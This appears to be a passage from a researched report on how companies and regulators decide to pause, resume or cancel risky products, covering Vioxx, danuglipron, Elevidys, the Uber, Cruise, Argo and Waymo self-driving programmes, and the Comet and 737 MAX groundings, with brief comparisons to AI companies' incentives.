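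The coin-toss formula gives a z of 20/√72, or about 2.4, for APPROVe and 16/√24, or about 3.3, for the heart attacks in VIGOR. The VIGOR figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the trial wasn't designed to count heart attacks, and anyone who searches through enough outcomes will find a striking one. Still, the evidence of some difference between the groups was at least as strong in 2000 as in 2004, and the argument during those four years was about what the difference meant.

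Merck's critics say it should have been able to tell that Vioxx was raising the risk of heart attacks. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in *The Lancet* in December 2004 and concluded that the extra risk was visible by the end of 2000. They found no sign that naproxen protected the heart strongly enough to explain the VIGOR result, which would have required it to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that the published VIGOR report had left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The VIGOR researchers replied that those three happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

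Merck argued that placebo comparisons were the right test and that they had looked reassuring until APPROVe. A 2001 analysis co-written by Merck scientists pooled trials with more than 28,000 patients and found no excess of heart problems compared with placebo. Merck also objected that Jüni's group had left out relevant data. An inquiry led by John Martin, a former federal judge, concluded in 2006 that executives had acted responsibly, although Merck's own board had commissioned it. The harm may also have been hard to detect. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* lists Vioxx among drugs whose very serious harms emerged only in later trials that used higher doses or ran longer.

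The critics have the better case, but mainly for a large trial of the heart risk rather than for immediate withdrawal. VIGOR probably didn't justify withdrawing Vioxx at once, since the benefit to the stomach was real and four heart attacks is a small number to base a decision on. It did justify a trial designed to settle the heart question, but Merck never completed one, and the answer came from a study of polyps. Meanwhile millions of people took the drug. A group led by David Graham of the FDA later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, some of them before VIGOR.

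Merck's incentives help to explain the delay. Sales of Vioxx in 2001–2003 alone came to more than $7 billion, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Sales aren't profit, and Merck had heavy legal costs on top of the settlement, but it is not clear that stopping in 2000 would have made the company richer. Merck never brought Vioxx back after withdrawing it, even though an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that it could return to the market.

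### Danuglipron: stopping over a single patient

Companies sometimes stop a drug on far weaker evidence. In April 2025, Pfizer announced that it was ending development of danuglipron, a weight-loss pill, after one of the more than 1,400 people in its trials developed a possible drug-induced liver injury (Pfizer, 2025). That participant had no symptoms and recovered after stopping the drug, and liver enzyme readings across all participants were in line with those for approved drugs of the same class.

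No stopping boundary could produce that decision, because one case has almost no statistical weight and might have been a coincidence. But a company can reasonably take one case seriously when so many people would use the product. A successful weight-loss pill could have tens of millions of users, and if the true rate were one in 1,400, there would be about 7,000 liver injuries for every 10 million users.

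Money probably mattered as well. Reuters' *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron* reports that Pfizer had already dropped a twice-daily version in late 2023, when most patients left a trial because of nausea, vomiting and other side effects. Eli Lilly was well ahead with a competing pill. Regulators, healthy people who want to lose weight, and their doctors would have been reluctant to accept a later drug with a liver warning. Pfizer cited "the totality of information", including recent input from regulators. It used the same wording under "other reason" in its notice to the EMA, the European regulator, although the form had a box for an unsatisfactory safety profile in adults.

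Pfizer was also able to drop danuglipron, a prominent programme, without leaving the obesity market. It still had another obesity pill in development, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy Metsera, a company with several obesity drugs, for up to about $10 billion.

### Elevidys: a refusal that lasted three days

Sarepta, a much smaller American company, had fewer other drugs to rely on. Its gene therapy Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Elevidys brought in about $820 million in 2024, nearly half of Sarepta's product sales. The company disclosed in March 2025 that a patient had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and disclosed a second such death in June. Both patients had already lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta suspended shipments for other patients who could not walk.

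In July, news emerged that a third patient had died of liver failure, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to carry the gene. On 18 July the FDA halted the company's trials of related therapies and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying that it saw no new safety problem in patients who could still walk and would keep supplying them.

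The FDA's request was not binding. The agency can put a clinical trial on hold immediately, but forcing a company to withdraw an approved treatment is a slower legal process. It publicised Sarepta's refusal the same day, and the company's shares lost about a third of their value. On 21 July Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the following evening, saying it wanted to preserve a good working relationship with the agency. That relationship mattered because the FDA still had to rule on other Sarepta treatments.

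The full pause lasted less than a week. The FDA had also been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. On 28 July it concluded that Elevidys hadn't caused the death and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. Sarepta had not changed the product. In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label with its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure, and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. The agency also required a safety study of about 200 patients. For those who can't walk, Sarepta began testing whether sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, would protect the liver.

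Sarepta halted the drug for patients who couldn't walk only after a second death from the same cause, and that restriction will last unless the sirolimus work succeeds. For patients who could walk, Sarepta may well have been right that the evidence didn't justify stopping. Its refusal still shows how a company behaves when a regulator asks it to suspend a product that supplies nearly half its sales, and how much the regulator can achieve in a weekend through informal pressure.

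### How often is harm the reason?

These four drugs are unusual in that all of them became known for their dangers. Low enrolment is the most common reason for stopping a trial, while harm accounts for a larger share of abandoned drugs than of stopped trials. The table below compares these reasons, along with weak results and business reasons. Its trial figures come from the large register study by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues and two narrower counts, *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* and *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States*. Its drug figures come from *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016), which followed 640 new treatments that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008, of which 344 failed.

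| What the study counted | Safety | Weak efficacy or futility | Business or strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,561 stopped trials in all fields (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | 3.4% | 7.6% | – |
| 2,202 cardiovascular trials (*Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*) | 5.3%, including ethics | 8.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,975 American cancer trials (*Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States*) | 4.6% | 7.4% | – |
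| 344 failed late-stage drugs (*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*) | 17% | 57% | 22% |
| 174 failed drug candidates, 2013–2015 (*Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*) | 24% | 52% | 21% |

When a company gives up a drug in late development, it is usually because the drug doesn't work well enough. Safety accounts for roughly a fifth of cases, and business reasons for about the same. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found a similar split over a longer period. They averaged 36 sets of figures from 1963 to 2016 and attributed about 77% of failures to biology (efficacy, safety and how the body handles the drug) and 23.5% to commercial, strategic and other reasons. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, and a high biological share supports their case that animal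 tests predict poorly, but their figure is close to what the other studies found.

These categories overlap. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* planned to separate safety reasons from efficacy reasons but often couldn't, because sponsors tended to cite the overall balance of risk and benefit. A drug like danuglipron could go in any of the three columns. Business reasons are also the hardest to check from outside. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found published results for only six of 74 trials of drugs that failed commercially.

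## What ended the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise?

Companies' business reasons for giving up a programme are easier to check for self-driving cars than for drugs, because the earlier accidents left extensive records. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), each stopped testing or carrying passengers after one of their cars ran over a pedestrian. Neither programme exists today, but the accidents led only to suspensions. The cancellations came almost 33 months after the accident at Uber and 14 months after the one at Cruise, and had more to do with money than safety.

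### Uber stopped in a day and restarted in nine months

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had more than 1,000 employees in early 2018. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, had described self-driving technology as essential to the company's survival. ATG was central to Uber's strategy, but Uber's revenue did not depend on it, because the unit earned nothing yet and Uber could keep using human drivers.

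On the evening of 18 March 2018, an ATG test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

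The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to prevent false alarms and give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and the engineers had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

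The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could interfere with ATG's radar, and had not fully replaced it. In autumn 2017 it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, when Cruise was using two, according to Fortune (2019).

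Uber had some warning. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though supervisors rarely checked the cameras inside the cars. Someone with authority could have responded by keeping the second crew member. Given that warning, Uber halted too late to prevent serious harm.

Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its sites on 19 March, soon after Herzberg's death. A week later Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing there. Uber had already parked its cars, but the order meant that it could no longer decide on its own to resume testing in Arizona. Until then Arizona had not required companies to apply before testing, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the causes of the crash. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

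Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It had put a second person back in each car, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software accounted for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and in Uber's own simulation of the crash, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also moved safety staff out of the development team's control and let any ATG employee ask for a suspension of testing. Uber had largely set its own condition for restarting, based on an internal and an outside review, but the changes addressed the faults that investigators found.

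Uber kept the programme for two more years. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In February 2020 California gave Uber a new permit to test with safety drivers. Then the pandemic sharply reduced demand for Uber's rides. The company cut about a quarter of its staff, and chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi was under pressure to show a profit.

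In December 2020 Uber transferred ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora, in return for about 26% of the combined company. The next day Uber announced a similar deal for its flying-taxi unit, which had never had a fatal crash, so it is hard to blame the Tempe accident for the sale of ATG. Uber was getting rid of expensive projects that were years from earning money, and ATG's engineers carried on their work at Aurora.

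### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise had got further than Uber and was charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated passenger service. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's service on 10 August 2023, although the city had wanted safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Eight days later, the DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet while the agency investigated recent crashes, including one with a fire engine.

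On the night of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The fullest account of what followed is a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's managers had spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They decided to show regulators a 45-second video and wait for questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves. What each audience learned therefore depended partly on the internet connection:

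| Audience | First contact | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Connection problems disrupted the video. Cruise sent a copy that day, but its written reports left out the dragging until November |
| California DMV | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video, with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped |
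| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly, and officials immediately asked why the car had moved again |
| CPUC | 3 October, by phone | Nothing. Cruise sent the video on 19 October |
| Journalists | From the night of 2 October | Nothing. Their clip ended before the Cruise car hit her |

The afternoon meeting gives Cruise's account some support, because officials who could see the whole video did notice the dragging. It also makes Cruise's silence in the earlier meetings harder to excuse. Its staff knew that the connection was poor and that nobody had asked the obvious question. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed.

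On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two concerning the danger posed by the cars and two concerning what Cruise had said or left out. The suspension had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the accident, show that it had tested a fix and account for its failure to share complete information. It could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

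Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city. No state had ordered it to, though NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October. In early November Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that it said would have kept the car still after the collision.

Cruise had a remedy for the specific fault about a month after the accident. If that fault had been the only obstacle, driverless service might have resumed within months. But the DMV also had to decide whether to believe Cruise's evidence that the remedy worked, and Cruise never got its California driverless permits back. The fault and the loss of trust both helped cause the suspension, though the loss of trust probably explains its length better.

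### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive them. It did not interview the regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation.

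That admission is the stronger evidence, since Cruise made it against its own interests. It still doesn't prove that everyone in the briefings was lying. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and this one concerned the written report to NHTSA rather than the briefings. The video Cruise sent the same day showed the dragging, which would be strange in a careful cover-up. Either way, Cruise left regulators to discover the most important fact about the accident themselves.

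Cruise's penalties were small, totalling about $2.1 million. The CPUC collected $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* added $1.5 million in September 2024, and the criminal fine in November was $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, as SFist (2024) reported. GM later estimated that closing the robotaxi business would save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, which is more than the three penalties combined.

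Fines on that scale would hardly affect a company that weighed its expected losses against the cost of delay. But a permit suspension makes continuing illegal, even if continuing would still be profitable.

The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its safety measures, including any results that Cruise decided would require it to shrink its operations. In effect, Cruise had to write a rule for cutting back and show it to its regulator. GM ended the robotaxi programme 11 weeks later, before the rule had a real test.

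### GM decides to stop paying

In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. After the accident, 11 employees involved in the briefings left, chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff. GM still put in another $850 million in mid-2024, and Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in several cities. Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that, until the day of the cancellation, GM said it was committed to relaunching the service.

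GM (2024) announced on 10 December 2024 that it would no longer fund robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to Mathews. Chief executive Mary Barra told analysts that building and maintaining a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital", as quoted in RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM planned to move Cruise's engineers to work on driver-assistance features for its own cars.

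Cruise largely ran itself, but GM controlled the money. GM's plan formally needed the approval of Cruise's board, but GM owned about 90% of the company and had agreements to raise its stake above 97%. Robotaxis were Cruise's whole business but a loss-making sideline for GM, whose car business had revenue of about $172 billion in 2023. GM, which had the power to stop the programme, could therefore comfortably survive the cancellation, while Cruise could not.

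The Cruise decision also suggests a limit to escalation of commitment. Barra had backed Cruise for years and had reason to feel responsible for the $10 billion, yet she ended the programme. Unlike the small drug companies with a single candidate, GM could move its money and engineers to other work. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Cruise than to GM in this respect, but neither has a parent company with another large business.

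### Argo AI closed without an accident

GM had an obvious reason not to say that its cars were unsafe or that regulators distrusted it, so its explanation needs to be checked against another case, such as Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen jointly controlled. Argo had about 2,000 employees and a valuation of more than $7 billion in 2020, and by 2022 it was testing cars without drivers in Miami and Austin.

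Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that Argo had failed to attract new investors. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. The closure did not follow an accident like Uber's in Tempe or Cruise's in San Francisco, and no regulator had ordered Argo to stop. Ford shifted to driver assistance, as GM did two years later, and Volkswagen continued working on self-driving with other partners.

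| | Uber | Cruise | Argo AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering accident | March 2018 | October 2023 | None |
| First to order a halt | Uber | California DMV | – |
| Final decision | Uber, December 2020 | GM, December 2024 | Ford and Volkswagen, October 2022 |
| Could it still test with safety drivers at the end? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main reason for closing | Cost and distant profits | Cost and competition | Distant profits and lack of investors |

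All three closures followed years of heavy spending with little revenue, and in each case the owner had another business to rely on. These conditions can end a programme without an accident, as they did at Argo, and even a death may not end one while investors are still willing to fund it, as at Uber. Cost therefore best explains the three cancellations, while safety and lost trust explain why Uber and Cruise had earlier suspended work.

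In Cruise's case, the accident and the commercial explanations are partly linked. The suspension left Cruise paying engineers for over a year without fare revenue while a rival expanded, so its own absence contributed to the competition that GM cited. Without the accident, GM might have funded Cruise for longer, though Ford's decision suggests that GM could still have ended the programme eventually.

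An owner with other businesses may still tolerate long periods of losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has funded Waymo through many years of them. Alphabet had more cash than Ford or GM, and by 2024 Waymo's service was growing quickly enough to justify the expense.

### What did Waymo gain?

With Cruise gone, Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides in San Francisco. It opened its service there to everyone in June 2024 and began charging for rides in Los Angeles the same year. Waymo went from about 10,000 public rides a week in May 2023 to more than 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. By then it had also raised another $5.6 billion. The market-research firm YipitData estimated that by November Waymo had about as many rides as Lyft within Waymo's San Francisco service area.

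Not all of Waymo's growth came from Cruise's absence. Before Cruise's accident, Waymo was already forecasting a tenfold increase by summer 2024, and it reached 100,000 rides a week that August, roughly on schedule. Cruise's absence more clearly gave Waymo a lead, which Cruise would have had to spend heavily to close even after its suspension ended.

### Suspensions in 2025 and 2026

Later suspensions have usually been narrower. In April 2025, Amazon's Zoox paused its driverless cars after an empty one collided with another car in Las Vegas. The company updated the software on 270 vehicles and resumed within weeks.

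Waymo has been less willing to stop when the request comes from a body with no power over its permits. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Waymo declined, and the district couldn't force it to comply. Waymo recalled its software in December but kept operating.

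On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted five days after the second incident, compared with 22 days after Cruise's accident, and did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets.

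Waymo then stopped freeway rides for passengers in its other markets, although the ban applied only in California. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued to test on freeways outside California with people behind the wheel. Waymo lost much less by extending the halt than Cruise did by stopping everywhere, since passengers could still take Waymo's cars on ordinary streets.

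Waymo's defence is that its cars crash far less often than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is a good argument against taking all of its cars off the road, but a weak one against this ban, because a low average crash rate does little to protect road crews if the cars keep entering closed lanes.

The DMV had also tried a milder response first, restricting Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and the company had taken corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), but its cars were back in a construction zone by November. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action is effective. Whether this works better than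 the first restriction depends on how the DMV tests the repair, since a plausible fix and a recall in June did not solve the problem.

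## Do aircraft makers cancel an airliner after crashes?

Aircraft makers rarely give up an airliner after a crash, even when the design was at fault. Airlines or regulators ground it, the manufacturer changes the design, and the aircraft goes back into service. Repair is usually the cheapest option because an airliner in service already has customers and orders, and a replacement can take most of a decade to develop. Uber and Cruise also repaired their self-driving cars after an accident, but those programmes earned little and their owners eventually stopped funding them. The main risk in repairing an airliner is resuming flights too early, as happened with the first jet airliner in 1954.

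### The Comet flew again before anyone knew why it had crashed

British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), a state-owned airline, began carrying passengers in the de Havilland Comet in May 1952. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up while climbing over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

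BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services at once, without a government order. The next day it helped set up a committee of its own engineers, de Havilland staff and members of the Air Registration Board, which set technical standards for British aircraft. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the committee listed every cause it could think of, including engine fire, faulty controls and metal fatigue (cracking under repeated loads) in the wings, and recommended changes to guard against them. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland's designers did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because a test section had survived about 18,000 pressurisations in 1953 and the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights.

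The Air Safety Board, which advised the transport minister, admitted on 5 March that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation. It said the same unknown fault might have caused a crash near Calcutta in 1953, which an Indian inquiry had blamed on a storm. It still recommended that the Comet return to service after the modifications and some flight tests, because "everything humanly possible" had been done. The Air Registration Board also saw no reason to wait longer. The two boards' opinions were not fully independent, since Lord Brabazon chaired the Air Registration Board and sat on the Air Safety Board. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, 71 days after BOAC had withdrawn them.

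Sixteen days later another Comet broke up while climbing near Naples, and all 21 people on board died. BOAC stopped its Comet flights again, and the minister withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, without which it could not carry passengers. Flight's *DH Comet Situation* (1954) reported that the whole production programme was "frozen".

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones the cabin split at the corner of a window. The Elba wreckage later showed fatigue at a similar opening in the roof.

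De Havilland's own fatigue test had misled it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The company had first pressurised its test section to twice the normal level to prove its strength. This made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue, and the company then used the same section for the fatigue test. Aircraft in service had never undergone such high pressure, and their cabins could fail after about 1,000 flights. In 1956 British rules began to require a fresh cabin for fatigue tests.

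The conditions for resuming flights in March could not have revealed this fault, because a few test flights can't expose a weakness that appears after about 1,000. Officials also let flights resume while the navy was still searching for wreckage. The front of the Elba cabin reached the investigators only on 15 April, a week after the second crash.

In their defence, nobody in March expected the navy to recover as much wreckage as it did, and a strict rule against flying until the cause of a crash is known could ground an aircraft forever. But the cabin failed in the tank test only about ten weeks after the decision to run it, roughly as long as the first suspension lasted. Ordering the test in January might have saved 21 lives, although the engineers had less reason to choose it before the second crash made their other explanations less likely.

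Resuming flights before the cause of a failure is known can be safe if the repair works whatever the cause is. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries overheated on two aircraft. Investigators had not established the cause when the FAA let the 787 return that April. But Boeing's engineers had planned for the battery to fail again, and had put each battery in a steel enclosure that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside, whereas the Comet's engineers had tried to remove every cause they could imagine. When a battery cell failed on a parked 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the enclosure contained the damage.

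### What did the delay give to Boeing and Douglas?

The Comet crashes put de Havilland's survival in doubt, according to Ellis's *How de Havilland survived after Comet crashes*, but the company kept the programme. Sir Arnold Hall, who led the technical investigation, told the inquiry that the aircraft needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening (Papers Past, *"Slight" Changes Needed*). In February 1955 the minister told Parliament that the Comet 1 would need "extensive and costly modifications" before airlines could use it again, but that BOAC was considering an order for 20 of the later versions (Hansard, 1955). De Havilland gave up the Comet 1 but repaired the design, and the Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, four and a half years after the second grounding.

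By then de Havilland had lost its lead. Boeing's 707 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic the same month, and the Douglas DC-8 entered service in 1959. Pan American, the main American international airline, had ordered three Comets in 1952, but in 1955 it ordered 20 707s and 25 DC-8s. Boeing built more than 800 707s and Douglas built 556 DC-8s, while de Havilland built 114 Comets across all versions.

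The grounding probably explains only part of that gap. Boeing committed to a jet prototype in 1952, before any of the three break-ups, and the 707 could carry roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4. Without the crashes, de Havilland might have sold many more aircraft in the mid-1950s, but airlines would still have had good reasons to switch later. The investigation also taught de Havilland's rivals about fatigue in pressurised cabins. The FAA notes that Boeing and others designed their jets to be "fail-safe", with backup paths for the load if one part cracked.

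### What did Boeing know between the two MAX crashes?

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

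Boeing quickly understood that MCAS was involved. On 6 November it warned airlines about false sensor readings and pointed pilots to an existing emergency procedure. It also began rewriting the software. Boeing had known since 2017 that most MAXs lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

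In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its pilots had begun the emergency procedure that served as the temporary remedy, but they could not regain control.

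Boeing's financial interests did not clearly favour a halt after the first crash, Lion Air's. The grounding after the second crash lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, or $1 billion a month. At that rate, a five-month voluntary halt after the first crash would have cost $5 billion. Spending $5 billion to avoid a $20 billion loss makes financial sense only if the chance of that loss is above 25%. The FAA's estimate implied a chance of at most about 20% over five months, and less for the few hundred MAXs then in service.

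The comparison is rough because a short voluntary halt might have cost less per month and the $20 billion excludes lost orders. But a company that read the evidence correctly and counted only its own losses could plausibly have kept the MAX flying. A regulator responsible for protecting passengers should not have accepted the same odds.

### Who grounded the MAX, and who stopped the factory?

The regulator with the closest knowledge of the aircraft was among the last to act:

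| Date in March 2019 | Who acted |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAXs |
| 11 | China became the first country to ground the aircraft, and Indonesia followed |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union banned MAX flights |
| 13 | Canada grounded the MAX, followed hours later by the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the MAX. It reversed itself the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two flights. Boeing also recommended a suspension that day, though it said it remained confident in the aircraft. China and the others had acted mostly because the crashes looked alike. Any country could close its own airspace to the MAX, so the FAA's hesitation could delay the halt only in the United States.

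Boeing kept building MAXs for ten months after the grounding, even though it could not deliver any, but cut output from 52 a month to 42. By December 2019 it had about 400 finished aircraft in storage, and the FAA had made clear that approval would not come that year. Boeing stopped production in January 2020 to save cash and limit the number of stored aircraft, though no regulator had ordered it to stop. It restarted production slowly in May.

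The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, and its conditions dealt directly with the known causes:

- Boeing's new software compared both sensors, activated only once per event and could not overpower the pilots.
- The alert for disagreeing sensors had to work, and Boeing had to separate some of the wiring.
- Pilots had to train in a simulator.
- FAA staff, rather than Boeing's, had to approve each new MAX before delivery.

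Other regulators did their own checks. The European Union approved the aircraft in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023. MCAS has caused no crash since. The MAX's return to service succeeded, unlike the Comet's first return, but took more than eight times as long.

### The cost to Boeing and the gain to Airbus

MAX deliveries fell from 256 in 2018 to 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. In 2019 and 2020 combined, cancellations and other removals from the order book exceeded new orders by 665, partly because of the pandemic. In 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Shareholders sued its directors as well. Boeing was still making settlement payments to the Justice Department in the third quarter of 2026, totalling about $0.7 billion that quarter.

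Airbus overtook Boeing as the largest airliner maker in 2019, delivering 863 aircraft to Boeing's 380. But its deliveries of the A320 family, the MAX's direct competitor, rose only from 626 to 642. Airbus's factories were already near capacity, so an airline that wanted to abandon the MAX had to wait years for an Airbus. The wait saved Boeing much of the business it might otherwise have lost. AI companies have less such protection, because many of their customers can switch to a rival's model within days.

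Airbus gained more from the years of delay to the MAX 10, the largest version. Airbus's competing A321neo had been in service since 2017. Boeing had expected to deliver its first MAX 10 in 2023 but now expects to in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Airlines still have 1,555 MAX 10s on order, more than 30% of the MAX backlog.

### The door plug and the production cap

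On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that Boeing had failed to refit the four bolts that held the panel in place at its factory. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and began letting inspected aircraft fly again less than three weeks later.

Missing bolts are much easier to fix than a flawed control system, but they raised doubts about everything else the factory had built. The FAA therefore limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a step that *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls unprecedented. The cap resembles pacing more than a halt, because Boeing could keep building aircraft but had to satisfy the regulator before building them faster.

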